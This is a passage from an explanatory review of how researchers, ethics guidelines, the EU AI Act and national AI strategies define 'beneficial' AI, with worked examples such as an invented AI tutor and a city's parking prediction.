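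An interaction with an AI system is beneficial if it improves at least one of these sets. The benefit is weak if the interaction improves only freedom, judged by everyday preferences. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music without the user having to find a phone. The benefit is meaningful only if the interaction improves real freedom, judged by basic capabilities, or the maximal life plans, judged by considered values.

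The definition of "improve" has two conditions. For every option in the old set, the new set must contain one that is at least as good. At least one option in the new set must also be strictly better than at least one option in the old set.

As written, these conditions don't quite match London and Heidari's explanation. Suppose a person can have tea or coffee and prefers coffee. An AI system that changes nothing counts as a weak benefit, because each drink is as good as itself and coffee is better than tea. The conditions also leave out gains for someone who starts with no real freedom, although London and Heidari say that lifting a person above the minimum is the most significant kind of benefit. That person's old set is empty, so there is no b that could satisfy the second condition. Both problems would disappear if the second condition required at least one new option that no old option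 equals or beats.

A deeper objection is that the definition looks at one person at a time. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) points out that more capabilities don't always mean more flourishing, citing the capability to become a hitman. If someone's considered values favour that career, an AI system that makes it possible improves their life plans and, by this definition, gives them a meaningful benefit. London and Heidari's separate rule that no interaction may push a person below the basic minimum would protect the victims, but they leave largely open whose interactions an assessment has to include.

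### One pupil under three definitions

In an invented case, Ana left school at eleven, as girls in her village usually did, and has come to want very little schooling. Now an adult, she would like to be able to read receipts and bus timetables. An AI tutor could teach her that in a few short lessons, or it could offer a full course leading to a school certificate.

In an assistance game, the tutor compares its options using its estimate of what Ana wants. Suppose the short lessons are worth 3 to her, while the full course is worth 10 if she would value it and −4 if she would only resent the lost evenings. If p is the probability that she would value it, the full course is better when 10p − 4(1 − p) > 3, that is, when p is above one half. Nearly everything Ana says and does lowers p, so the tutor gives the short lessons. It could try a sample lesson first, but that might change what she wants,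 and Russell has not settled whether the tutor should then follow her earlier preferences or her new ones.

O'Keefe's approach compares Ana's life with and without the tutor. If education would improve her health and income, the full course looks better. Companies have little reason to sell it to someone who doesn't want it and can't pay. If a charity was about to teach her the same things, the tutor would add little. O'Keefe also values autonomy, but he gives no rule for how hard the tutor may press her.

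By London and Heidari's standard, offering Ana the full course could be a meaningful benefit even if she turns it down, because they assess the options people have before choosing. Making her take it would be paternalism, which they allow towards a competent adult only if she is unaware of some important fact, nobody can tell her in time, the person acting knows what she would choose if informed, and the burden on her is proportionate. The tutor has plenty of time to explain the course, so it should offer the course and accept a refusal.

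The capability definition handles this case best because Ana's low expectations don't remove the option. But this depends on a minimum level of education that someone else has set. Above that minimum, the definition relies on her own values, which London and Heidari treat as fixed, so the problem of adaptation returns.

Recent work has not settled which definition to use. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes that AI should actively help people flourish, and draws on several theories of the good life without choosing between them. It therefore gives Ana's tutor no guidance where those theories disagree. The traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues listed are easier to check. For example, a truthful model goes no further than the strongest claim it can support. But a tutor could be perfectly truthful and still do little to improve Ana's life.

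### Letting society decide

Another option is to build AI that follows society's combined views, so that designers don't impose their own. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) argues that designers would still have to make three ethical choices.

Designers must first decide on **standing**, meaning whose views count. If a self-driving car learns only from its passengers, people outside the car have no say, and it may drive faster and pollute more. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. Future generations and animals also have no say unless designers include them.

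The next choice is **measurement**, or how to find out what those views are. Baum describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that watches her drive will learn to hurry, while a car that asks how she ought to drive will learn to save energy. Different measurements can give very different results. In 41 studies of how people value the future, estimated discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes future gains worth more than present ones, to infinity, which makes future gains worth nothing.

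Finally, designers need a method of **aggregation**, a way to combine the views. Suppose three villagers vote on Ana's tutor. The first ranks the full course first, then the short lessons, then no tutor. The second ranks the short lessons first, then no tutor, then the full course. The third ranks no tutor first, then the full course, then the short lessons. By two votes to one, the villagers prefer the full course to the short lessons, the short lessons to no tutor, and no tutor to the full course. Whichever plan they adopt, a majority would prefer a different one. Counting how strongly each villager feels could settle the choice, but then somebody has to compare the strength of different people's feelings.

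Designers can't avoid these choices by letting the AI work them out, because the AI needs some starting procedure. Baum compares this to voting rights. In the United States and elsewhere, women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

This argument refutes the claim that consulting society makes designers neutral. It is a weaker reason not to consult society, and Baum accepts that consultation can reduce how far designers impose their own views. Designers could also explain their three choices and let other people challenge them, which is harder with values a designer has built in without saying so.

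The danger of manipulated preferences comes from people as well as from machines. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's views to bias the AI systems that follow them, and lists Russell's approach as one of those at risk.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, by Kevin Baum (not the Baum cited earlier) and Slavkovik, distinguishes social aggregation, which combines different people's views, from moral aggregation, which combines different moral considerations. The villagers need social aggregation, while O'Keefe would need moral aggregation to weigh Ana's wellbeing against her autonomy, even if he were the only person deciding.

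Research on the social kind continues with *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), which takes a social choice approach to collective consent. The British research agency ARIA funded the work as part of a project on aggregating people's safety preferences for AI. Even a perfect method for agreeing on which systems are safe enough would not determine which ones are beneficial.

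## Ethics principles and AI for social good, from 2016

A few researchers looked for an exact definition of benefit, but many more organisations wrote lists of principles. The Partnership on AI, founded by large technology companies, published its tenets in 2016, and the Asilomar list followed in January 2017. Companies, ministries, trade unions and professional societies soon wrote their own. Jessica Fjeld, a Harvard lawyer who studied these lists, recalled in the Berkman Klein Center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020) that in early 2018 a new set seemed to appear "every other day".

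A principle here is a short statement of what people who build or use AI ought to do. It is not law, and breaking it carries no penalty. Google, for example, published a list of principles in June 2018, after staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. The first was "Be socially beneficial", and Google said it would go ahead with a project where it believed the likely overall benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. The measure is therefore total benefit against risk and the judge is Google, which answers two of the questions from the first section. The principle doesn't specify "for whom", so the invented diagnostic tool would probably pass.

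Google also listed uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025 it dropped that list but kept the comparison of benefits and risks.

### What the reviewers counted

Several teams tried to find out what the AI ethics guidelines had in common. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena collected 84 of them for *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019). Brown and colleagues later gave the number as 85, but it is 84 in both the preprint and the published article.

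Jobin and colleagues started from four web pages of links, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles", followed up references and kept looking for new documents until 23 April 2019. They included institutional documents that referred to AI or a closely related concept in the title or description and took a moral position. One researcher attached 3,457 tags to relevant passages. Of these, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers sorted them into eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) in 60, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47 and beneficence (doing good), the sixth most common, in 41.

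In 2020, Fjeld and colleagues published a review of 36 sets of principles, which they sorted into eight themes. Brown and colleagues report that 64% of the sets promoted the idea that AI should benefit society, while only a third dealt with long-term effects or access to the technology. The 64% is well above the 49% that Jobin and colleagues found for beneficence, probably because the two teams used different sets of principles and different categories.

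*An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (Franzke, 2022) covers 70 documents that universities, non-governmental organisations and companies published between 2017 and 2020. Franzke found that most of the writers had not adequately defined "ethics". Franzke also found utilitarian tendencies, the habit of judging by overall results that Patrick Lin had noticed in the Asilomar Principles. According to Brown and colleagues, Franzke saw no real consideration of the possibility that a technology should not be developed at all, and attributed this to a presupposition that technological progress "simply constitutes the 'good'". If so, many of the writers assumed that developing AI was beneficial before they set out any principles.

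### Benefit for customers, humanity or all sentient creatures

Jobin and colleagues found that issuers of AI ethics guidelines often mentioned promoting good, or beneficence, but rarely defined it. The few definitions varied widely and included better human senses, flourishing, peace and happiness, socio-economic opportunities and economic prosperity. The references in the preprint show that the issuers also disagreed about who should benefit.

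| Who should benefit | Some of the issuers |
|---|---|
| Customers | Deutsche Telekom; a US software industry association |
| Everyone | DeepMind's ethics unit; the South Korean government |
| Humanity | OpenAI; Telefónica; the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence |
| Society | Smart Dubai; the White House under President Obama |
| As many people as possible | Future of Life Institute; Partnership on AI |
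| All sentient creatures | Université de Montréal |
| The planet | Tieto, a Finnish technology company; UNI Global Union |

These groups can have opposing interests. A company could benefit its customer, the health service that buys the hypothetical diagnostic tool, while rural patients got worse care. A policy of benefiting all sentient creatures would include farm animals, so a system that made meat cheaper to produce could count as a harm rather than a benefit. Some issuers also named several beneficiaries without ranking them. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, called for benefits to humanity, to as many people as possible and to the planet.

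The issuers also proposed different ways of showing that AI does good. The software association pointed to customer demand, which comes close to equating "beneficial" with "profitable". The engineering association IEEE wanted new measures of human well-being. DeepMind's unit wanted to work more closely with the people affected.

References to avoiding harm outnumbered references to doing good by about three to two. Jobin and colleagues suggest that people may give more weight to bad things, or that the organizations issuing the guidelines wanted to restrain developers. It may also be easier to agree on harms than on benefits, since a Finnish bank and a trade union, for example, can both oppose discrimination without agreeing on what a good society looks like.

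### Did the principles converge?

Jobin and colleagues reported a "global convergence" around the five most common principles, and people have often repeated the claim without its qualifications. Each principle appears in more than half of the 84 documents, but none appears in all of them. The five principles are missing from 11, 16, 24, 24 and 37 documents, which adds up to 112 absences. Because 112 is more than 84, these counts would be possible even if no document contained all five. Some documents do contain all five, but how many can't be calculated from these counts.

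The word "global" is also too strong. The United States and the United Kingdom produced 34 of the 84 documents, and African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies. The team included only documents in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and its list has no documents from China.

The reviews' findings also differ from each other. Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) compared several reviews in *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* and found that justice and fairness was the only principle they all treated as core. Yet it is not among the three values Franzke found most often, which were transparency, privacy and security.

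Issuers often meant different things by the same word. Some used "justice" to mean removing bias from data, while others used it to mean letting people challenge a decision. Public bodies tended to stress the effects on jobs. Companies wrote about discrimination less than other issuers. Solidarity, which includes sharing the gains from AI with people who lose their jobs, appeared in only six documents. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also found meaningful differences between sectors despite their apparent consensus.

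The principles can also conflict when developers apply them. Jobin and colleagues point out that collecting larger and more varied data may reduce bias but makes it harder for individuals to control their data.

Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on principles might achieve little. Many lists of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. But doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have formal duties to that patient, and can lose their licence. AI developers mostly work for companies whose interests may differ from those of the people their systems affect, and they have no comparable profession to discipline them.

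Birhane (2021), in *Automating Ambiguity*, makes a similar complaint about benefit in particular. Birhane acknowledges a general consensus that AI can and should benefit humanity, but calls the sentiment "vacuous" without an analysis of how AI benefits and harms different groups. That seems right for "benefit" but too harsh for principles such as transparency, because legislators can turn a word that everyone accepts into requirements that courts can enforce. The European Union later did this with several such principles.

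### How Europe's guidelines lost their red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked it to write ethics guidelines and then policy and investment recommendations. The group published a draft of the guidelines in December, received comments from more than 500 contributors and delivered the final version in April 2019.

Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that 23 of the 52 members came from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM. Including lobbying associations, industry had 26 members, or half the group. Only four members were experts in ethics, and ten organisations worked on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the group had no academic expert on data protection, while the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, including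 by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

The main dispute was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting them. After several workshops, they proposed banning the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, AI systems that hide that they are AI, and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger says industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. The final version presents such uses as "concerns" and includes passages on weighing principles against each other.

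At the European Parliament in March 2019, Metzinger (2019) described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated". A few weeks later, in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud" and accused industry of "ethics washing", meaning that companies hold debates about ethics to delay or prevent laws. Haggstrom (2019) had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final text, and shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

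There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group stopped discussing legislation in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late, and that this gave companies more time before any binding rules. But their account of the negotiations relies heavily on Metzinger and Pachl, and the head of the lobbying association they blame most declined to comment.

Industry influence also doesn't explain every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI that becomes conscious or independent of people. Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. According to a footnote, some members took these possibilities seriously, but many others thought them unrealistic.

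Floridi welcomed the final guidelines in *Establishing the Rules for Building Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group wrote in the guidelines that it did not intend them to replace or discourage regulation. Even Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the document was the best yet produced on the subject. His complaint that nothing in it was non-negotiable goes a little too far, since the text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. But a company can accept a general statement about dignity much more easily than a list of products it must not build.

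The group also removed beneficence ("do good") from its main principles, a change that got less attention. It had been the first of five in the December draft. The final version, the most prominent European attempt to say what AI should be like, has four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system reaches its results). Doing good remained only in one of seven more detailed requirements, "societal and environmental well-being". One practical reason to prefer this is that the maker of a video game or a spam filter can more easily show that the product prevents harm than that it does good.

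### Which principles became law

In June 2019 the same group recommended banning AI that scores individuals on a mass scale, restoring one red line within three months. Two ethicists from the group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its white paper of February 2020. But the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, covers most of the red lines, with exceptions.

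| Red line proposed in the expert group | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned where it leads to unjustified treatment or to penalties in an unrelated setting |
| Automated identification by face | Police may not use it live in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| AI that hides what it is | Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
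| Autonomous weapons | The Act does not apply to purely military systems |

This is evidence against the strongest ethics-washing charge, that the guidelines would prevent laws altogether. It fits the weaker charge that the guidelines would delay them, since the bans took effect in February 2025, nearly six years after the guidelines came out.

The Act also turned several of the group's general principles into duties for makers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. They have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, explain the system to the organisations that use it and make human oversight possible. The Act leaves another principle, societal and environmental well-being, mainly to voluntary codes. A company may therefore have to prove that its system is accurate and supervised, but not that it benefits anyone.

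In one case, the law does define a kind of benefit, though only by subject. Developers may reuse personal data in an official testing programme only for a substantial public interest in a listed area, such as health, the environment, energy, transport or public services.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, followed a similar path. In 2020 its committee on AI received *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), a report by two of the researchers behind the 2019 review. The treaty the Council opened for signature in 2024 has principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation, but none on beneficence.

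Voluntary standards have given more attention to benefit. In 2020 the IEEE published IEEE 7010, a standard for assessing how an AI system affects human well-being. Developers who follow it choose indicators, consult the people affected and keep measuring after release.

### AI for social good as a working definition

Researchers who wanted to use AI against disease or hunger could not wait for a law to define "good", so many used the phrase "AI for social good" and matched their projects to the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that United Nations members adopted in 2015. By this definition, a project is good if it helps with one of the goals. The definition is substantive, in Berendt's terms, and its advantage is that governments had already agreed on the list.

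But the goals include economic growth and industrial innovation as well as ending poverty, so the maker of nearly any successful product can claim that it serves one of them. Several groups therefore proposed stricter tests.

*AI for Social Good* (Tomašev et al., 2020) gives ten guidelines for partnerships between AI researchers and organisations that work on social problems. It calls for clear goals, realistic expectations of AI, long-term partnerships, and review for ethics and human rights at every stage. It also says that simple solutions have value, which is about as close as any of these tests comes to considering whether the health service should hire nurses instead of using AI.

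In *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), Floridi and colleagues define AI for social good as AI that prevents, reduces or solves problems that harm human life or the natural world, or that enables developments that are socially preferable or environmentally sustainable. "Socially preferable" does not specify whose preferences count. Their seven design factors, supported with 27 cases, are more precise. For example, developers should state requirements that a test could prove false, release a system in small steps, and guard against people gaming the data it relies on. They should also fit interventions and explanations to the people who receive them.

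Cowls and colleagues (2021) built a database of 108 projects. To qualify, a project had to address at least one of the UN goals, use some real form of AI, have run in the field for at least six months, show evidence of a positive effect and have little or no evidence of serious side effects. The last condition can exclude a project only if someone has looked for side effects, so the diagnostic tool would qualify on its average results unless the health service published separate figures for rural patients. According to Brown and colleagues, Cowls and colleagues also argue that projects should go where needs are greatest and not just where the benefits are, which would favour those patients.

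In practice, researchers had not distributed their efforts this way. Shi, Wang and Fang (2020) reviewed more than 1,000 papers on AI for social good and, according to Brown and colleagues, found that topics were chosen ad hoc and geographic coverage was unbalanced. Researchers may well choose problems for which they already have data and partners, which are not necessarily the worst problems.

Brown and colleagues cite a survey of 1,018 people in Taiwan, who thought AI held the most promise for the UN goals on health, education and industry. Respondents saw the worst trade-offs in the goal of reducing inequality, and the researchers took this to reflect a belief that richer countries would gain most. The survey used a convenience sample, screened for education and internet access, so it isn't representative of Taiwan as a whole. But it shows that people may expect AI to advance one goal at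 the expense of another, in which case knowing that a project serves a UN goal isn't enough to judge whether it is good.

Ben Green objected to the whole approach in *"Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2019), arguing that computer scientists had hardly discussed what "good" means and relied on vague ideas of which parts of society were good or bad. He compared their method to a "greedy" algorithm, which always takes the step that looks best at the moment. To pay six cents with coins of four, three and one, a greedy algorithm takes the four first and ends up using three coins, though two threes would do. Similarly, small technical improvements can each help a little and still lead away from a larger reform.

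Green's comparison has limits. Someone with an untreated illness gains from a small improvement now, and nobody can be sure the larger reform would have come. Few people would dispute that a better flood warning does good. The objection matters more when people disagree about the institution that uses the tool. A police department may see a system that predicts where crime will happen as social good, while residents of the areas it selects may think they are already policed too much. Either side could cite the UN goal of peace, justice and strong institutions.

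## How national AI strategies describe benefit, from 2016

Governments could fund research, train workers and pass laws, whereas most organisations that published AI principles could only advise. From 2016, governments began publishing plans for using these powers. The White House published two reports on AI policy in October 2016. In 2017 Canada issued what many people regard as the first national AI strategy, and China and Finland followed within the year. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) counted 95 countries with a strategy by the end of 2025.

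A national AI strategy typically defines AI, gives examples of its use, lists opportunities and threats, and sets goals and measures. Officials writing one must explain what AI is good for, and researchers can compare many strategies to see which answers recur.

### Which goals governments name

Faveri and Bhasin read the 74 strategies they could obtain in English, counting updated versions separately, and recorded which goals, methods and principles each contained.

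| Content of the strategy | Number out of 74 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

An earlier and smaller count also put economic aims near the top. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, found economic competitiveness among the objectives of 95% of strategies, ethical or responsible AI in 85% and social welfare in 55%. These figures are rough, because the paper gives its sample size as "15-20" strategies and its table lists none published after 2021, although it describes trends up to 2025. Azin and Zandhessami also found national security in 45% of strategies, more than twice the share in the larger study, so the results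 depend a good deal on which strategies researchers choose and how they sort the goals.

"Becoming an AI leader" is an odd way to describe a benefit, because it compares a country with other countries instead of with its own past. A health service could diagnose more patients correctly without moving its country up any ranking. Fifty-nine governments also cannot all lead the world, although some aim to lead only their region. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub.

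Governments wrote much less about who should benefit from AI and who should make decisions about it. Faveri and Bhasin single out Zambia's 2024 strategy for stressing inclusion and equitable benefits, and find few others like it. Fewer than 30 of the 74 strategies encouraged public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that governments have adopted ethical language more widely than commitments to put it into practice.

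The table alone doesn't prove that conclusion, though it is plausible. A government may leave human rights out of its AI goals because its constitution already protects them. The method also gives a single sentence the same weight as a whole chapter. Azin and Zandhessami tried to correct for this by scoring how fully each strategy developed its objectives. Economic competitiveness and scientific leadership got the most detail, while ethical AI was a common objective but often got little.

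### The story four governments told

In *Talking AI into Being*, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) examined why governments thought they needed AI, using 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. They included anything that a government had officially labelled an AI strategy and that contained some policy measures, so the collection is mixed. It includes China's 2017 development plan, Germany's 2018 strategy, a speech by President Emmanuel Macron and the summary of a White House meeting with industry.

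They used interpretative discourse analysis, which focuses more on how a text builds its argument than on which measures it announces. They first read all the documents closely, without sorting them by country, and noted recurring themes. They then grouped the themes into four building blocks and worked out how these formed one story.

National AI strategies begin by presenting AI as inevitable. China's planners wrote that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Some officials presented this change as a complete break with the past, and others as the next in a line of national achievements. An American official, for instance, placed machine learning in a tradition that included American oil and American medicine. Both accounts treat AI as something that happens to people and that nobody seems to have chosen.

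National strategies also describe AI as necessary because other countries are pursuing it. The US Department of Defense warned that failing to adopt AI would contribute to a decline in prosperity and living standards. The German government wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". In arguments like these, the survival of a way of life depends on the economy, and the economy depends on technology.

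The strategies also describe the future as uncertain, with great hopes and great dangers, which they say creates a need for leadership. Macron told his audience they could count on him to build the renaissance Europe needed. Bareis and Katzenbach find this step somewhat inconsistent with the first, since an unstoppable force leaves little for leaders to decide. But the two can be reconciled, because leaders who can't stop a change can still decide how to respond to it.

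The story affects the meaning of "beneficial" mainly by changing what people compare AI with. If AI is coming anyway and the only alternative is to fall behind, nobody needs to ask whether something else would do more good. The health service in the first section would then choose only between buying the diagnostic tool now and buying it later than its neighbours, and the table would no longer include the nurses. Franzke found a similar pattern in ethics guidelines, whose writers rarely considered that it might be better not to develop a technology.

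None of this shows that the four governments were wrong. Bareis and Katzenbach didn't test whether AI was inevitable or necessary, because they follow a theory in which the truth of such a story matters less than why people need it. They did write in 2021 that recent advances were "severely hyped". AI has advanced so quickly since then that the officials who predicted great disruption now look more reasonable than they did. Even if those officials were right about the scale of the change, whether it will be good, and for whom, is a separate question.

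### Four visions of who gains

The four governments told the same story but wanted different things from AI.

| Government | What AI was meant to bring | Who was meant to gain |
|---|---|---|
| China (2017) | Higher living standards, public safety and social stability | The people, and the authorities who govern them |
| United States (2018) | Growth and new industries through free markets | American workers and industry |
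| France (2018) | Earlier diagnosis, care in areas short of doctors, clean transport | Humanity, and the French economy |
| Germany (2018) | Competitive manufacturing, security, efficiency and sustainability | Every citizen, and German manufacturers |

These differences could change a decision about the hypothetical diagnostic tool, which made care worse in rural areas. The French government named areas short of doctors, which gave officials a reason to reject the tool. The American documents that Bareis and Katzenbach quote contain no such reason, and if an American company made the tool, its sales would count as a benefit.

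One of the benefits promised in China's plan goes first to the government. Officials wrote that AI could help them "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and so keep society stable. A citizen who wants to organise a protest could reasonably call the same system harmful.

The study may overstate the contrast between countries because it compares different kinds of documents. A president's speech at a famous college will sound more philosophical than an official's industrial plan, whatever their governments later do.

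### Fear, hope and a mandate

In *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed a larger set of 22 strategies from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. Over six months, one of the researchers also took part in three national committees that were drafting strategies, and the team interviewed three policy experts. They took their main evidence from the texts and used the fieldwork to understand the context and check their interpretations.

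They found three recurring narratives. In the first, governments attach social values to AI. "Good AI" serves people and improves their prosperity, health and wellbeing, while "bad AI" displaces them or invades their privacy. The German government, for example, wrote that technology should ease people's burdens and that employers should consult workers when introducing it.

The second narrative presents AI as familiar and even national. Germany used the slogan "AI made in Germany", and the Czech government pointed out that a Czech writer had coined the word "robot". Finland reminded readers that they already asked their phones for advice.

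The third narrative contrasts fear with hope to make action seem urgent. Belgium's strategy promises in its first pages that AI can "set us free" and warns that the country risks falling behind. Finland's warns of large-scale unemployment. The strategies then call on teachers to learn new methods and on designers to build in security from the start.

The interviews suggest that officials had practical reasons to keep the promised benefits general. One adviser described setting "very generic goals", oriented to the common good, and creating "something like a political mandate for action". A ministry with such a mandate can later justify many different measures under the same plan. The organisers of the Asilomar conference had also welcomed vagueness, but to start a discussion rather than to get permission to act, as these officials did. Another adviser said that in one country the president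 had "imposed the rhetoric".

Three interviews can't establish why officials in 21 countries chose their words. Bucher and colleagues also state that they did not measure readers' feelings or trace any effect on what people did. This limits their main idea, "normative entrainment through affect", which means that readers come into emotional and intellectual alignment with a policy text. They show that the texts contain material that could have this effect, but leave open whether it did.

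As a check on the researchers' reading of the strategies, software scored each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but most documents had some negative ones, and Austria's and Iceland's had noticeably more. This supports the claim that hopeful and worrying passages appear together. It is weaker evidence of fear, because the scoring method was built for social media posts and may score a dry sentence about cyberattacks as negative.

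Bucher and colleagues also found the language of inevitability and global races that Bareis and Katzenbach had described. But the later study cites the earlier one, and both teams received money from the same Norwegian research project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected studies would be.

### One promise under four questions

Some of the promised benefits are specific enough to examine. In 2018 the German government predicted that "looking for a parking space will soon become a thing of the past" because connected cars would use AI to find the nearest free space.

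The prediction compares driving with the system to driving without it. It leaves out other ways a city could shorten the search for parking, such as running more buses or charging more to park. People who own a connected car benefit directly. Other residents might gain from less traffic, or lose if easier parking leads more people to drive.

The implied measure is the time drivers spend searching for parking, and the system's effect on it depends on how full the street is. Suppose 100 cars are looking for 120 spaces. Some drivers circle because they can't see the free spaces, and the system saves them time. With 120 cars and 100 spaces, 20 drivers will fail to park even with the system. If only half the cars are connected, those 20 will mostly be people with older, unconnected cars. The system would then mainly change who parks, but a survey of its users would still show a great success.

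As for who judges, the government made the prediction and did not say who would check it.

### Which machines count as AI

People have to decide which machines count as AI before they can judge whether AI does good. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compares the definitions that AI researchers prefer with those in policy documents, using a scheme from the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The scheme separates definitions that compare a machine with people, such as the imitation of human intelligence, from those that compare it with an ideal, such as achieving a given goal as well as possible.

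One study surveyed AI researchers twice in 2019, with 98 people in the first survey and 86 in the second. Only 18 people in the first survey wrote a definition of AI, and 72% of them defined it against an ideal standard. The second survey asked everyone to choose between example definitions, and 65% chose one that used an ideal standard. The study also examined 40 policy documents, where 57% of the definitions compared AI with humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

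The gap is probably real, but it isn't purely between researchers and policymakers, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of the 40 documents. The documents were also written for general readers, who may find a comparison with people easier to follow than a technical definition.

The choice of definition can decide which systems a law covers. Of the researchers surveyed, 80% agreed that cameras that read number plates use AI, but members of the survey team had earlier found that government employees did not class them as AI. A city's AI law could therefore leave out a system that its police use every day. The researchers surveyed were also more likely to see discrimination (83%) and economic inequality (82%) as relevant to AI than a threat to humanity's existence (42%). Krafft and colleagues warn that definitions that compare AI with humans could shift attention from present harms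 to future ones.

Policymakers could overlook benefits in the same way. An official who pictures AI as an artificial mind may promise cures for diseases but miss a program that sends ambulances by faster routes.

Krafft and colleagues inferred that documents defining AI as human-like neglect present harms, but they did not test this. In 2020 they could treat human-like AI as hypothetical, but language models that hold conversations and write software now easily fit such a definition. Number-plate cameras still don't, so the risk of overlooking simpler systems remains. They recommended a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, so it includes the cameras. The EU later put a similar definition into the AI Act.

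### From words to budgets

Bareis and Katzenbach also claim that national AI strategies help bring about the future they describe. A government announces a vision and pays for laboratories, training and infrastructure to support it. The people who receive the money then have a reason to keep the plan going, and politicians who made promises come under pressure to deliver. Over time, it becomes harder for the country to choose a different path. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) summarises this as a self-reinforcing "lock-in", in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept.

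The mechanism is believable, but the evidence for it comes mainly from studies of other technologies. Testing it for AI would require tracking spending for years and estimating what would have happened without the strategy. Bareis and Katzenbach did not do this, and they acknowledge that plans meet resistance and that governments fall. They also note that American AI policy changed substantially after the 2016 election, which suggests that an early vision doesn't always bind the next government.

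The official account of AI remained in dispute in Europe. *The Stories We Govern By* cites Bakiner's analysis of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, which found that the groups responding disagreed about what AI is, how far law can guide technology and how much the law should intervene.

Budgets are a more direct check on what governments value. In *European Strategy on AI*, Foffano, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2020) examined 15 national strategies from the EU and kept only the passages that attached a sum of money to a current or future plan. Four strategies had no such passages. In the other 11, the researchers recorded 49 items and sorted them by purpose.

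Only two of the 49 fell under "society": Dutch research on how AI affects work, and Danish spending on digital welfare services. Eight concerned investment in companies. Five governments wanted an ethics committee to supervise AI, but none gave details of its resources. Malta, one of the five, set aside €1 million a year to promote itself abroad as a technology centre.

The result depends on what counts as social good. Foffano and colleagues also discuss education under that heading, and adding its 12 items raises the total from two to 14. Belgium's plan to invest at least €1 billion by 2030 partly concerns health care but is listed under general national funds. Counting items also ignores how much money each one involves. The sums are easier to compare within the Netherlands, where the government put €18 million into a supercomputer and €2.3 million into a call for research on explainable,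 socially aware and responsible AI.

Foffano, Scantamburlo and Cortés (2022) reached a milder verdict in a later version of the study, *Investing in AI for social good*. They concluded that governments do put money into social good, especially through education, but undervalue other measures, such as bringing several disciplines into technical courses and getting different groups to talk to each other.

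Even a generous budget shows only what a government planned to buy. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) accepts that ethical language can influence practice, but points out that including it in a strategy does not show that the people affected can influence decisions. To show that they can, a researcher would need records of who objected to a system, which official had to respond and what changed as a result.

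A government can also make its promises easier to check. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores policies partly on whether they provide a way to measure AI's effects on society. The German government could have done this for its parking prediction by timing how long drivers with and without connected cars searched for a space, before and after the system arrived.

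## What machine learning papers treat as valuable, from 2020

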